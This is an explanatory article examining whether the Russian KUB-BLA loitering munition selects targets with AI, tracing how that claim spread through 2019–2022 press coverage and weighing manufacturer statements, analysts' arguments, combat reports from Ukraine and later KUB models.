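# The KUB-BLA loitering munition and the claim that it recognises targets with AI

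## What is the KUB-BLA, and how can such a weapon find its target?

The KUB-BLA is a small Russian loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can circle over an area before it dives into a target and explodes. ZALA Aero, a drone maker in Izhevsk, developed it. The company's parent at the time, the Kalashnikov Group, presented it publicly in February 2019. "Kub" is Russian for cube, and the weapon is also called the KYB-UAV or Kub-UAV. Russia has used it in Syria and Ukraine.

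People argue about the KUB-BLA because in March 2022, as photographs of its wreckage in Kyiv began to circulate, journalists and analysts reported that it could identify targets with artificial intelligence. It has since been a stock example in debates over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. If the KUB-BLA works like that, the soldiers who launch it do not know exactly what it will hit. If a person picks the target and software only steers, it is closer to a slow version of the guided missiles armies have had for decades.

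### The unveiling and the published figures

Kalashnikov unveiled the drone on 17 February 2019 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, as Aviation Today's *The Russian KUB-BLA drone* (2019) reported. It displayed a half-scale model. Matthew Bodner (2019), writing for Defense News, asked Kalashnikov how the drone delivered its payload but had received no reply by the time of publication. He had to rely on Russian media for the fact that the drone blows itself up.

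A release by Rostec, the Russian state corporation that part-owns Kalashnikov, gives the KUB-BLA a speed of 80 to 130 km/h, a flight time of 30 minutes, a payload of 3 kg, and dimensions of 1,210 by 950 by 165 mm. Rostec did not label the dimensions. Sources usually take 1,210 mm as the wingspan, but the defence publisher Janes takes it as the length and gives a wingspan of 950 mm. Janes also reports that the motor is electric, and Army Technology reports that the drone takes off from a pneumatic catapult. In TASS's *Russia's top brass, Kalashnikov gunmaker discuss deliveries of 'kamikaze' drones to troops*, a Rostec manager named lightly armoured vehicles and fortifications as the drone's targets.

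Rostec gave no range for the KUB-BLA. A figure of about 40 km circulates, but it is better supported for a later model, the KUB-2-2E. Ivan Khomenko of the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reported it for that model from a 2026 exhibition. ARMSNET's *KUB-E Russian Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* lists 25 km for the KUB-E, the export version of the original, but ARMSNET is an anonymous database and weak evidence.

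The published speed and flight time also limit how far away a target can be. In 30 minutes, the KUB-BLA can fly about 40 km in a straight line at its slowest speed of 80 km/h, or 65 km at 130 km/h. The second distance is probably too high, since an electric drone drains its battery faster at full speed. At 80 km/h, a target 20 km away takes 15 minutes to reach, which leaves about 15 minutes for searching. A target at 25 km leaves about 11 minutes, and one at 40 km leaves none.

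*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 weapons of this class, and the models built to attack people or armour can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and 6 hours. The KUB-BLA's flight time is near the bottom of that range, so the person or program searching for the target has to find it quickly or have information in advance about where to look.

### Who owned the maker

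In February 2018, a year before the KUB-BLA's unveiling, Kalashnikov held 51% of ZALA Aero, according to Rostec's *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018). Rostec had just sold part of its stake in Kalashnikov, keeping 25% plus one share, enough to block major decisions. In 2019, ZALA Aero was therefore the subsidiary of a mostly private company in which the state kept a veto, so the usual description of the maker as "state-owned" is imprecise for that year.

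ZALA Aero now appears to belong to Aleksandr Zakharov, its founder and chief designer. By July 2023 he had a controlling stake in CST, one of the group's main drone manufacturers, though The Moscow Times (2023) still described CST as part of Kalashnikov. The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation*, which drew on hacked company emails and Russian tax data, describes a private group owned mainly by Zakharov, with the state holding a minority stake in one entity. A new holding company, ZALA AERO JSC, followed in 2024, and OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and firms, names Zakharov as its owner. However, StateWatch's *How Sanctions Loopholes Allow the Makers of the Italmas Drone to Keep Operating*, from June 2026, still places ZALA Aero within Kalashnikov, while ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) describes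 it only as "affiliated". It is unclear whether Kalashnikov has kept any shares.

### What the maker said about targeting

Rostec's release describes how the drone gets its target in one sentence: the drone delivers its load to "manually set target coordinates or to the image from the guidance target load". The first option means that someone types in a position. The second is ambiguous, and the later dispute over AI was largely about what it meant.

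The "guidance target load" is presumably the camera. The image could then be live video on which an operator marks an object, a stored picture that software compares with the ground below, or live video that software searches for targets by itself. Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its 'suicide drone' in the MENA region* reproduced a second English version of the sentence, in which the coordinates themselves are "specified manually or acquired from" the payload's targeting image. On that wording, the camera might only supply a position, to which the drone then flies as it would to any other.

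Other statements from the launch do not settle how the drone finds its target. TASS reported that it can hover, detect a target and then attack it from above, which could mean that either software or a person watching a screen detects the target. Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said that the drone reaches its target whether or not the target is concealed. This is a sales claim, but it fits guidance by coordinates better than guidance by images, since a camera is little help in finding a concealed target.

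### Four ways to reach a target

The simplest method is to fly to a point on the map. A scout or another drone finds the target, the operator enters its coordinates, and the autopilot steers there by satellite navigation and dives. The drone needs no camera, and no radio link after launch. It will miss, however, if the coordinates are wrong or the target has moved. A KUB-BLA flying at 80 km/h needs 15 minutes to cover 20 km, and a truck that drives off at 30 km/h when the drone is launched will be 7.5 km away by then. The method suits buildings, trenches and parked equipment, provided that nobody is jamming the satellite signal.

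A camera and a video link allow an operator to choose a target during the flight. The operator marks an object in the video, and software called target lock then keeps the weapon pointed at it. A basic version stores the marked patch of the image and looks for the closest match in each new frame, many times a second. The distance between the match and the centre of the picture gives the steering correction. The software does not need to classify the object, so it will follow a tank, a tractor or a patch of shadow. It can fail when smoke drifts across or a similar vehicle passes in front.

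Target lock depends heavily on the radio link until the operator chooses a target, because the operator needs video to make the choice. After that the drone can finish the attack without contact, which is useful because hills and buildings tend to block the signal as the drone descends. An operator who wants the option to call off the strike needs the link for longer. The Israeli Harop, which Bode and Watts describe in detail, works similarly. It flies by itself to a holding area, the operator directs it to the target area and selects a target on the video, and the drone tracks the target and dives. The operator can abort and attack again with the same aircraft.

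Automatic target recognition software compares sensor data with stored examples or learned patterns to identify the kind of object in view, and it can then propose a target for a person to approve. This requires much more from the sensor and the onboard computer. The object has to fill enough of the picture for its type to be visible, and a system that learns from examples needs the right ones. In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen argued that training images must closely resemble what the weapon will meet in combat, and that an enemy's vehicles are much harder to photograph in quantity than a commercial customer's fields or pipelines. Labelled satellite pictures do not solve the problem, because they train software to recognise objects as they appear from a satellite.

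The radio link must still carry a picture to the operator and an approval back to the drone, although a few still images might be enough instead of continuous video. The operator's work shifts from searching for targets towards judging those the system proposes. Bode and Watts doubt that this judgement is always meaningful, because a soldier close to the front, under stress and short of time, may simply trust the system. The concern is fairly strong for a drone that has 15 minutes or less to search.

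Finally, software can choose the target and strike it without human approval. The standard example is the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon from the maker of the Harop. Before launch, its operators set a loitering area and the radar frequencies to look for. The drone circles, listens for a matching signal, and dives on the source. If the radar shuts down, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. It needs no radio link, and people make all their decisions before the target appears. The sensor therefore has to distinguish targets from everything else on its own. This is fairly easy for the Harpy, because an air-defence radar broadcasts a recognisable signal, but telling an army truck from a civilian one with a camera is far harder.

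The Harpy dates from the 1980s, long before modern machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous with little or no AI. One that uses a good deal of AI can still wait for a person's approval. Whether the KUB-BLA uses AI is therefore a separate question from whether it chooses its own targets, though much of the commentary on it has confused the two.

These arrangements are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Target lock and automatic target recognition can both run on a camera, a processor and an autopilot, and video of the final dive may look the same in either case. Bode and Watts found that many loitering munitions sold as requiring human approval appear to have a latent ability to strike without it. The difference between the two modes may be a software setting.

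### The Orbiter 1K comparison

A Rostec executive called the KUB-BLA a "domestic analogue" of the Orbiter 1K, a loitering munition from the Israeli company Aeronautics. Allen treated the remark as important because more is known about how the Orbiter 1K finds its targets than about how the KUB-BLA does.

The Orbiter 1K takes off from a catapult and carries a daylight and infrared camera. According to FlightGlobal, it can navigate to its target by camera or along preloaded waypoints, under the control of a ground station. Allen says that operators at the station monitor the video and pick targets directly from it. A product listing on AeroExpo includes a video tracker, which target lock requires. FlightGlobal also mentions a "shoot and forget" mode, which does not necessarily mean autonomy. In ordinary military usage, the phrase means that the weapon needs no more guidance once it has its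 target, and it covers heat-seeking missiles whose target a soldier has chosen. If the Orbiter 1K does not detect its planned target, the operator can bring it back to land.

There is some evidence that the Orbiter 1K could not recognise targets by itself. EDR Magazine's *Orbiter 2, from ISR to Loitering Munition, the Aeronautics Sensor-to-Shooter mission package* lists automatic target recognition among the improvements in Aeronautics' successor to the 1K, the Orbiter 2 LM. The 1K presumably lacked this feature or had a much weaker version of it.

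How far this applies to the KUB-BLA depends on what the executive meant by "analogue". Allen thought the two aircraft looked nearly identical, but the Orbiter 1K has more than twice the KUB-BLA's wingspan and four times its flight time, with a similar warhead. Aeronautics' *Loitering Munition UAS* (2023) gives the Orbiter 1K a wingspan of 2.9 m, up to two hours in the air, a range of up to 50 km and a warhead of over 3 kg. The executive may have meant only that Russia now had a product for the same market. Still, the comparison favours the reading in which a person chooses the target on a screen, and does not support the one in which software chooses it.

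The KUB-BLA may have been simpler than the Orbiter 1K. ARMSNET's entry for the KUB-E mentions guidance to specified coordinates. Army Recognition reports that the KUB-E's control system can transmit commands in real time, which implies some kind of radio link but not necessarily a video feed with target lock. When Kalashnikov presented a much larger relative, the KUB-10ME, in February 2026, Rostec's *Kalashnikov Created Russia's First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026) named electro-optical guidance against moving targets as its "fundamental difference". If that ability was new to the family, the 2019 KUB-BLA could not follow a moving vehicle even after a person had pointed it out. This is only a hint, because Rostec did not specify which earlier models it meant.

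## Where does the claim that it recognises targets with AI come from, and is it supported?

The claim comes from two 2019 texts that campaigners and journalists combined over the next three years. The launch announcement for the KUB-BLA contained an ambiguous sentence about an image, and a ZALA Aero release was about image-recognition software but did not mention the KUB-BLA. The drone may still have had such software, but there is very little public evidence for it.

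### Two texts from 2019

RNT Foundation's *Russian Jam/Spoof-proof Kamikaze Drones?* (2019) reproduces an article that Kyle Mizokami wrote for *Popular Mechanics* three days after the launch. Mizokami wrote that, according to Kalashnikov, the drone could attack "based on an image uploaded to the control system". He added that, "if true", operators might choose a picture of an M-ATV, an American armoured truck, and the drone would look for similar vehicles.

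The M-ATV was Mizokami's own example, and the uploaded image seems to have been Mizokami's interpretation of the announcement. In other English versions, the image comes from the drone. The National Interest's *The Company That Makes the AK-47 Is Now Building Suicide Drones*, for instance, describes coordinates as being set manually "or in the image from the [drone's] guidance system". The difference matters because only an uploaded image would require software to do the searching.

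On 27 August 2019, six months after the launch, ZALA Aero announced AIVI, short for Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification. According to ZALA Aero's *New Technology Based on Artificial Intelligence AIVI* (2019), several cameras together cover everything below the aircraft, and an onboard computer sorts the objects in view by class and type in real time. The company claimed that AIVI could handle more than 1,000 objects at once and increase the area monitored in one flight 60-fold. ZALA Aero's *Keeping up with the times* credits neural networks, software that learns from examples. Air Recognition's *Zala Aero develops world's first artificial intelligence identification system* (2019) reported that the company showed the system at MAKS, an air show near Moscow.

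The uses ZALA Aero listed include finding people in dense vegetation, coordinating rescue teams, and spotting fires, illegal dumps and oil spills. The current English text describes AIVI as working "in conjunction with existing primary targets", which a reader could mistake for a reference to things to attack. The translation published by UAS Vision (2019) has "main target loads", a literal rendering of the Russian term for a drone's payload. The phrase therefore refers to equipment the drone carries.

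AIVI in this form would also have been an odd choice for the KUB-BLA, because a multi-camera survey system recovers its cost over many flights and the KUB-BLA flies only once. ZALA Aero could have adapted the recognition software to a single camera, but there is no sign of such a plan in the release.

### How the two texts became one claim

In October 2019, Jane's International Defence Review published an article by Dmitry Fediushko. Its headline described ZALA Aero as "pursuing" an AI-driven detection system but did not name a weapon.

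The link to the KUB-BLA was in print by December 2021. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), written for the campaign Stop Killer Robots and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten weapons. Its entry on the KUB-BLA combines three sources. Kayser took from ZALA Aero's product page that the operator specifies the target coordinates or the drone acquires them from its "targeting payload". The detail about uploading an image came from Popular Mechanics, but Kayser dropped the magazine's "If true" and attributed to Kalashnikov the idea that the image shows an "intended target type". Jane's was the source for the statement that the drone "reportedly has AI visual identification", capable of "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". If Fediushko had explicitly linked AIVI to the KUB-BLA, that would be the best evidence for the claim, but the words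 Kayser quotes do not link them.

A summary line in the same entry makes the stronger claim that the drone acquires coordinates "through automatic target recognition". Kayser's endnote for this line cites the same ZALA Aero page as the milder wording. Unless the page contained both versions, "automatic target recognition" was Kayser's interpretation of "targeting payload". Kayser did warn readers that promotional literature often leaves the real extent of automation unclear, and asked for corrections.

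Three months later the wrecks appeared in Kyiv, and the entry reached a much larger audience. Kallenborn's essay of 15 March for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (2022), cited PAX, which had cited Jane's, and said that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield". Kayser had mentioned the uploaded image and the AI in neighbouring sentences. Kallenborn combined them into a single procedure, in which soldiers give the drone an image and AI then recognises and classifies what the drone detects. Kallenborn also wrote that, according to the manufacturer, the drone could select and strike targets autonomously. The closest statement in the launch announcement is the ambiguous sentence about an image.

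WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (March 2022) seems to confuse the KUB-BLA with ZALA Aero's AIVI. It reported that the company's promotional material credits the KUB-BLA with "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time". That phrase appears word for word in the AIVI release as UAS Vision published it in 2019, where it describes AIVI. WIRED also wrote that the company first showed the KUB-BLA at a Russian air show, but the KUB-BLA debuted in Abu Dhabi, and the product ZALA Aero presented at a Russian air show was AIVI.

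The article included the caveat that it was "unclear if the drone may have been operated in this way in Ukraine". This applies only to how Russia used the drone, not to whether it has the feature. Will Knight, who wrote the article, made the same distinction in an interview in WNYC's *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War*. He said it was not clear that the drone was using AI to pick targets, but "the manufacturers boast that it can do that".

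WIRED quoted Kallenborn as saying that killer-robot technology "is here, and it's being used". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, warned that they would spread further unless more Western nations supported a ban. Three other experts quoted by WIRED were sceptical. Samuel Bendett of the think tank CNA doubted that Russia would release an AI-guided drone into a battle that its own troops could not make sense of. William Alberque of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought that Russia was not ready to deploy anything so sophisticated. Of the three, only Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, addressed whether the feature was real. He said that makers of these drones promote their autonomy when they often mean that the drone corrects its flight on the way to a target that an operator has identified. He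 was generalising about the industry, but his description fits what Kalashnikov had published about the KUB-BLA.

On 29 March, Fortune published *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, in which Kahn (2022) wrote that "in some cases" the drones carry software that searches for targets resembling stored images. A list of weapons beside the article omits that qualification and says that, according to ZALA Aero, the operator can upload a target image and the aircraft can then find similar targets autonomously. The list thus attributes to the manufacturer what Mizokami had offered as conjecture about the M-ATV. Unlike Kallenborn, however, Kahn wrote that an operator chooses whether to attack in either case.

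Reference pages then repeated the claim as fact. Army Technology's *Zala KYB Strike Drone, Russia* says AIVI is built into the drone, increases the area covered in a flight by 60 times and improves "lethality and autonomy". The 60-fold figure comes from the AIVI release, where it refers to how much ground a multi-camera survey can monitor. Army Recognition's *Russian forces in Ukraine use drone with Artificial Intelligence technology* recasts ZALA Aero's August 2019 announcement as one about AI that identifies "modern military equipment". A later Army Recognition article, *Russia confirms deployment in Ukraine of new KUB loitering munition*, calls AIVI a "notable feature" of the drone. These sources agree, but they are far from independent.

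### Allen's case against the claim

The most detailed rebuttal is Gregory Allen's CSIS commentary, which RealClearWorld's *Russia Could Use AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022) excerpted on 31 May. Allen argued that WIRED had relied on the AIVI release and the launch announcement, and that neither supports the claim.

Allen pointed out that the AIVI release never mentions the KUB-BLA or any military application. He is right about the KUB-BLA: Bode and Watts found no mention of it either, and there is none in the version now on the company's website. ZALA Aero edited that page in January 2024, but Allen and Bode and Watts had already published their findings. He may have slightly overstated the absence of military uses. ZALA Aero's current list of applications opens with "aerial reconnaissance", though in the same line as rescue work, and software that finds a chosen class of object in a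 forest would be useful to any army. But the company has continued to sell onboard AI for civilian work, such as the inspection of energy facilities described in its *Onboard AI for the Fuel and Energy Complex*. This doesn't rule out that ZALA Aero put similar software in a weapon without announcing it, but the AIVI release, the main document behind the claim, doesn't support it.

Allen then argued that the "image" from the payload, mentioned in the launch announcement, is what one would expect of an ordinary guided weapon with target lock. The versions of the announcement in which the image comes from the drone fit this reading well. The "operational range" of 7 km given by Defence Blog may also support it. The KUB-BLA's battery would take it several times as far, so 7 km could be the range of a video link, and someone would presumably be watching the video. But the figure is unexplained,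 so this is weak evidence.

Allen's comparison with the Orbiter 1K is also weaker than he suggested, because Bode and Watts cite early press reports that the drone could scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently. But the ambiguity of the KUB-BLA wording is enough for his purpose. He was answering people who treated that wording as evidence of AI, and it fits target lock just as well as recognition software, so it is not evidence for either.

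His point that training pictures are scarce bears on whether the claim is plausible, and it applies less to Ukraine than to NATO. In early 2022 the Ukrainian army mostly used Soviet-designed vehicles of types that Russia also owned and could easily photograph. Software trained on those pictures might have found a tank, but it could not have told a Ukrainian T-72 from a Russian one.

Allen had better evidence for Western equipment. An unnamed Russian military source had told the news agency RIA Novosti that reconnaissance and strike drones "will receive" a digital catalogue of NATO vehicles so that they could identify those vehicles automatically. The future tense suggests that the drones did not have the catalogue yet.

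Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security was also doubtful about the technology. He thought that drones able to use machine learning effectively to recognise targets were still "5 to 10 years" away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *War ethics* (April 2022). It probably took less time than that, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concluded that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. The V2U is a different weapon, so this does not contradict what Allen wrote about the KUB-BLA in 2022. But scarce data could only show that good recognition was unlikely, since a company can still install and sell software that works badly.

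### The argument from silence

Allen's case depends mostly on his remaining argument, that Kalashnikov would have advertised AI targeting if the KUB-BLA had it. The company was promoting the drone heavily to Russian and foreign customers and had boasted of its use in Ukraine. It had also said openly that it wanted to build a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks.

A company's failure to advertise a feature is strong evidence that the feature doesn't exist only if the company would probably have advertised it. Suppose someone is 30% confident that the KUB-BLA had recognition software. They think there is an 80% chance that the company would have advertised the software if it existed, and for simplicity they assume that the company would never have claimed it falsely. If they find no such advertisement, their confidence should drop to about 8%. If they think the chance of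 an advertisement was only 50%, it should drop to about 18%.

The marketing of a second ZALA Aero loitering munition, the Lancet, is a good reason to prefer something like the higher figure. Kalashnikov presented the Lancet in June 2019, four months after the KUB-BLA's launch, and the announcement in UAS Vision's *New Loitering Munition from ZALA Aero* (2019) calls it "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". The company was therefore willing to advertise autonomy that year, but as far as the published texts show, it did not use this language for the KUB-BLA. Allen quotes the same line about the Lancet, but only as a warning about what Russia might do next. The line supports his argument about the KUB-BLA better than the evidence he offers for that argument.

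Commercial incentives also support his case, because the manufacturer had reason to exaggerate what the KUB-BLA can do, yet seems not to have claimed that it recognises targets with AI. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog warns that much of the information about loitering munitions comes from sources tied to their manufacturers and tends to serve commercial agendas, which is normally a reason to distrust claims of autonomy.

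The argument is weaker for the drones that Russia actually flew in 2022 than for the one Kalashnikov was selling. If the Russian army had received an upgraded version, secrecy would have been normal, so silence would be weak evidence. Allen accepted that an upgrade was possible but doubted it, since nobody had produced evidence of one. Kayser also suggests that arms makers in general may play down autonomy because of the public debate about it. The Lancet announcement suggests that Kalashnikov had no such worries in 2019, though it may have become more careful later.

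### Where Bode and Watts differ from Allen

In May 2023, Bode and Watts agreed with Allen about the AIVI release. They traced the claims in English-language news and analysis to it, noted that it does not mention the KUB-BLA, and concluded that it was unclear whether the drone uses AI in targeting. They found references to AI for only two loitering munitions, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

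Bode and Watts disagree with him about the launch announcement. In their reading, the KUB-BLA appears to have two modes. Operators can enter coordinates for the drone to strike, or preload images of target profiles (the kinds of object to attack), and the drone searches for a match. They could not tell whether an operator checks the match before the drone strikes.

Allen takes the image to be live video and says a person picks out a particular vehicle before the attack begins. Bode and Watts take it to be a stored example, so the person picks only a type of vehicle and software finds a particular one, perhaps with nobody checking. This wouldn't require AI in the modern sense, because engineers have been matching camera pictures against stored ones for decades. Bode and Watts can therefore take seriously the idea that the KUB-BLA searches for its own targets while remaining unsure whether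 it uses AI.

The wording supports Allen's reading. Bode and Watts quote a translation that refers to "an image from a target guidance payload", which describes an image that comes from the payload rather than one loaded into it. Their reading resembles the Popular Mechanics account, in which the image is uploaded. Kayser had repeated that account and also commented on drafts of their study, so their reading may not be independent. They also quote a press report that the KUB-BLA can "only be used against static targets", and a drone with that limit could use coordinates alone for most attacks.

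On the operator's role, though, Bode and Watts's caution is better supported than Allen's confidence. Allen wrote that a human has already selected the target before the drone attacks, but he inferred this from the Orbiter 1K and from guided weapons in general. Neither he nor Bode and Watts cite a document in which the maker describes an operator approving a KUB-BLA strike.

No statement from ZALA Aero or Kalashnikov that would settle whether the KUB-BLA recognises targets with AI has surfaced in English-language sources. Later reports of AI concern other models. Khomenko (2026) called the KUB-2-2E "AI-enabled" in *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export*, and Janes reported that in August 2026 Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, claimed the KUB-10ME had an AI-supported homing seeker. Lushnikov's claim slightly strengthens the argument that the company's silence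 suggests the KUB-BLA lacks AI target recognition, because it shows that the company advertises AI in this family of drones when it has some to sell. But AI was a much bigger selling point in 2026 than in 2019, so the company had less reason to advertise it then.

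## What do its use in Ukraine and its later models show?

The maker has made no clear statement, so the remaining evidence is the KUB-BLA's combat record and the models that followed it. Neither shows any sign that software chose targets in 2022. The combat reports are consistent with a weapon that flew to coordinates someone had already found, and some sources say it had no camera.

### From Syria to Kyiv

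Reports disagree about when the drone was used in Syria. Bode and Watts repeat a claim that the Russian military tested it there between 2015 and 2018, before Kalashnikov had shown it to the public. Their sources are Deagel, an online weapons database, and the Russian site Avia.pro, neither of which is strong evidence. Russian state news agencies claimed in December 2021 that the drone had struck militants in the province of Idlib. Both dates could be right if prototypes were used first and the finished drone later. Cranny-Evans writes in *Russia receives improved KUB-BLA loitering munition* that the drone completed its state trials in 2021, which fits the later date.

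The KUB-BLA was first reported in Ukraine on 12 March 2022, in Podil, a neighbourhood in central Kyiv. Ukrainian officials said that the drone carried a kilogram of explosives with metal ball bearings, and that it came down on a tall building and set the roof on fire. Ukraine Weapons Tracker, a Twitter account that documents equipment from the war, posted about more of the drones on 14, 20 and 23 March and said they seemed to have serious problems detonating. Bode and Watts, who collected these reports, noticed that the drones were still clearly recognisable in the photographs and concluded that they had malfunctioned or that Ukrainian electronic warfare had brought them down.

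In May 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry released footage of a KUB-BLA striking one of Ukraine's US-supplied M777 towed howitzers. By October, Russian media were claiming that the army had used "several hundred" Russian-made loitering munitions, mostly KUB-BLAs and Lancets. LostArmour, a project that catalogues footage of strikes, had counted at least 44 documented uses of KUB drones by December 2023, or about two a month. Both figures could be right, since many launches leave no public video. But armies prefer to publish footage of hits, so the 44 documented uses probably overrepresent successful strikes.

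The drone's warhead also changed during this period. Cranny-Evans noted that in some videos the drone failed to damage its target unless it exploded very close by. The manufacturer modified the warhead between 2022 and August 2023. On 25 December 2023, Alan Lushnikov of Kalashnikov told Russian television that the first batch of drones with a more powerful warhead was on its way to the army, and called it in effect a new product. The documented strikes therefore involve more than one version of the drone, and findings about a KUB-BLA from late 2023 may not apply to those that fell on Kyiv.

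### Did it have a camera?

Bode and Watts quote a report in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, published two days after the Podil strike, that describes the drone as limited to static targets. The known strikes fit that description, since a howitzer in its firing position stays still long enough for a drone to reach it by coordinates alone.

Later sources suggest a reason for the limit. Cranny-Evans wrote that the KUB-BLA probably has no camera and seems unable to adjust its path once it begins its approach. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, also reported that the drone lacked a camera and could attack only stationary targets with known coordinates. *Умный охотник* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, describes the early versions as working strictly from set coordinates.

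If this is right, much of the argument over the "image" in the launch announcement doesn't apply to the drones Russia flew in 2022, because a drone without a camera can't lock on to a vehicle in a video or compare the ground with a stored picture.

The agreement between a Ukrainian and a Russian government outlet is somewhat reassuring, but both were introducing a newer model, which gave them a reason to make the old one sound primitive. Cranny-Evans was writing about the KUB-BLA itself, but his account is hard to make consistent. He also says that the operator can load an image of the target and that infrared sensors find the target at the end of the flight. The image would be useful only if those sensors produced a picture, and then the drone would have a camera after all.

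The camera may have been optional. Kalra (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, a report for Janes, says Kalashnikov can add an electro-optical payload to the KUB-2E. If the same was true of the KUB-BLA, the 2019 announcement could have described a version with a camera while the Russian army mostly flew one without. That is a guess, but it would explain why the company mentioned an image and later writers found no camera.

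In either case, other people and aircraft probably did most of the searching. Cranny-Evans thinks the KUB-BLA mostly works alongside reconnaissance drones. Звезда's *«Куб» ударил по пункту управления БПЛА и живой силе противника* (2026), a report by the Defence Ministry's television channel, describes such a strike. Aerial reconnaissance spotted camouflaged positions and a group of soldiers, and the crew passed the data to a command post before the drone's operator acted. The channel calls the weapon only "Kub", so it may have been a later model.

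### What a wreck or a video can prove

As the Podil drone shows, a crash site provides little evidence of how a target was chosen. Someone may have chosen the building it hit, or jamming may have pushed it off course on the way to another. A drone that selected its own targets could also have hit the building and burned its roof.

Strike videos have a similar problem. If the KUB-BLA had no camera, another aircraft must have filmed its attacks, so the footage contains nothing from the operator's screen or the drone's own sensors. It shows what the drone hit, but not whether a person had entered the target's position beforehand.

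The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A person steering by video would be unlikely to make that mistake, so software was probably in control at the end. But the footage does not show whether a person or the software chose the vehicle.

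Recovered electronics would be much better evidence. The simplest check is for an image sensor, because the drone cannot recognise anything by sight without one. A video transmitter would suggest that an operator was meant to watch. A powerful processor would make onboard recognition possible, and the software stored with it might include a trained model and the list of objects it can distinguish. A mission log could show whether the target of a particular strike came from an operator's command or from the drone's own detection. Failing that, a detailed account from an operator would help, though one published by an army at war warrants some scepticism.

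Ukraine's Defence Intelligence has examined the V2U in this way. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the agency called the drone's ability to search for and select targets with AI its "key feature". Mezha Media's *GUR revealed details of a new Russian AI drone* adds that the drone's small Chinese-made computer uses an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a processor module suited to running neural networks. This does not prove the claim, because the same module could run target lock or help the drone navigate by landmarks, but it makes the claim much more credible than a brochure would.

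Investigators have taken apart many other Russian weapons. According to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*, the British think tank RUSI examined 27 of them in 2022 and found at least 450 foreign-made components. The Institute for Science and International Security has analysed the Lancet-3's parts. Ukrainian intelligence has published components of the Lancet and the Scalpel (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones*) and of a newer drone, the Klin (Levytska, 2026, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals components of Russia's new AI-powered Klin drone*).

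No component analysis of any KUB drone appears to have been published, even though several KUB-BLAs came down in Kyiv nearly whole. This is slight evidence that the drones contained nothing remarkable, since Ukrainian intelligence had good reason to publicise a Russian drone that chose its own targets. But in March 2022 the people defending Kyiv had more urgent work than writing reports on drone electronics, and whoever examined the wrecks may have kept the results secret.

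### What Russian machine vision could do by 2025

The Institute for the Study of War dates Russia's first use of drones with machine vision, which it uses to mean target lock, to the middle or end of 2023, with the Lancet-3. It noted that these drones could not tell targets apart by themselves and still relied on a person to identify them.

If that date is right, the KUB-BLAs fell on Kyiv more than a year before Russia used even target lock in combat. The date comes from public reporting, which could have missed an earlier use. Still, automatic target recognition is harder than target lock, and it would be surprising if Russia had fielded it first, in a cheaper drone from the same maker.

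The Lancet's history is also a reason to be cautious about marketing claims. Four years after Kalashnikov advertised the drone's autonomy, its lock-on mode was new to the battlefield, and according to the Institute for the Study of War, the mode still had glitches in early 2024. In February 2024, Western experts questioned whether the drone could reliably recognise objects at all.

By June 2025, Russian developers had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that completes its strike autonomously after an operator chooses the target. A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist had described a more advanced Russian drone that carried a Jetson module and flew in groups of two to six. It reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator authorising the strike. The description resembles the V2U, and Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.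 The institute nevertheless judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Both had put more effort into drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and need no AI.

Since then Russia has added more AI while still using fibre-optic cables. CSIS's 2026 judgement that the V2U was likely fully autonomous supports the earlier reports. 24 Канал's *Окупанти почали застосовувати новий ударний БПЛА "Куб-10МЄ", який анонсували раніше* (2026) summarises two observations that the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov made in autumn 2026. He described Russian drones that navigate by comparing images of the terrain, and fibre-optic Molniya drones that could fly 30 km into Ukrainian territory. Terrain navigation is another use of image software that people easily mistake for target selection, but a drone can recognise a river bend and still fly to a point that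 a person chose.

### The KUB-2E and KUB-2-2E

Kalashnikov introduced the KUB-2, the Russian army's successor to the KUB-BLA, in December 2024. A Ukrainian drone reportedly intercepted one the following month, which Khomenko describes as the KUB-2's first observed combat use.

The company showed the export version, the KUB-2E, in Abu Dhabi in February 2025. Kalra, who spoke to a Kalashnikov official there, reported that it strikes preset satellite-navigation coordinates and needs a crew of three. A reconnaissance drone, the Skat 350M, can send it the coordinates. Kalra reported no claim of AI, but in August 2026 Российская газета reported that the KUB-2E has an optical system that uses AI to resist jamming.

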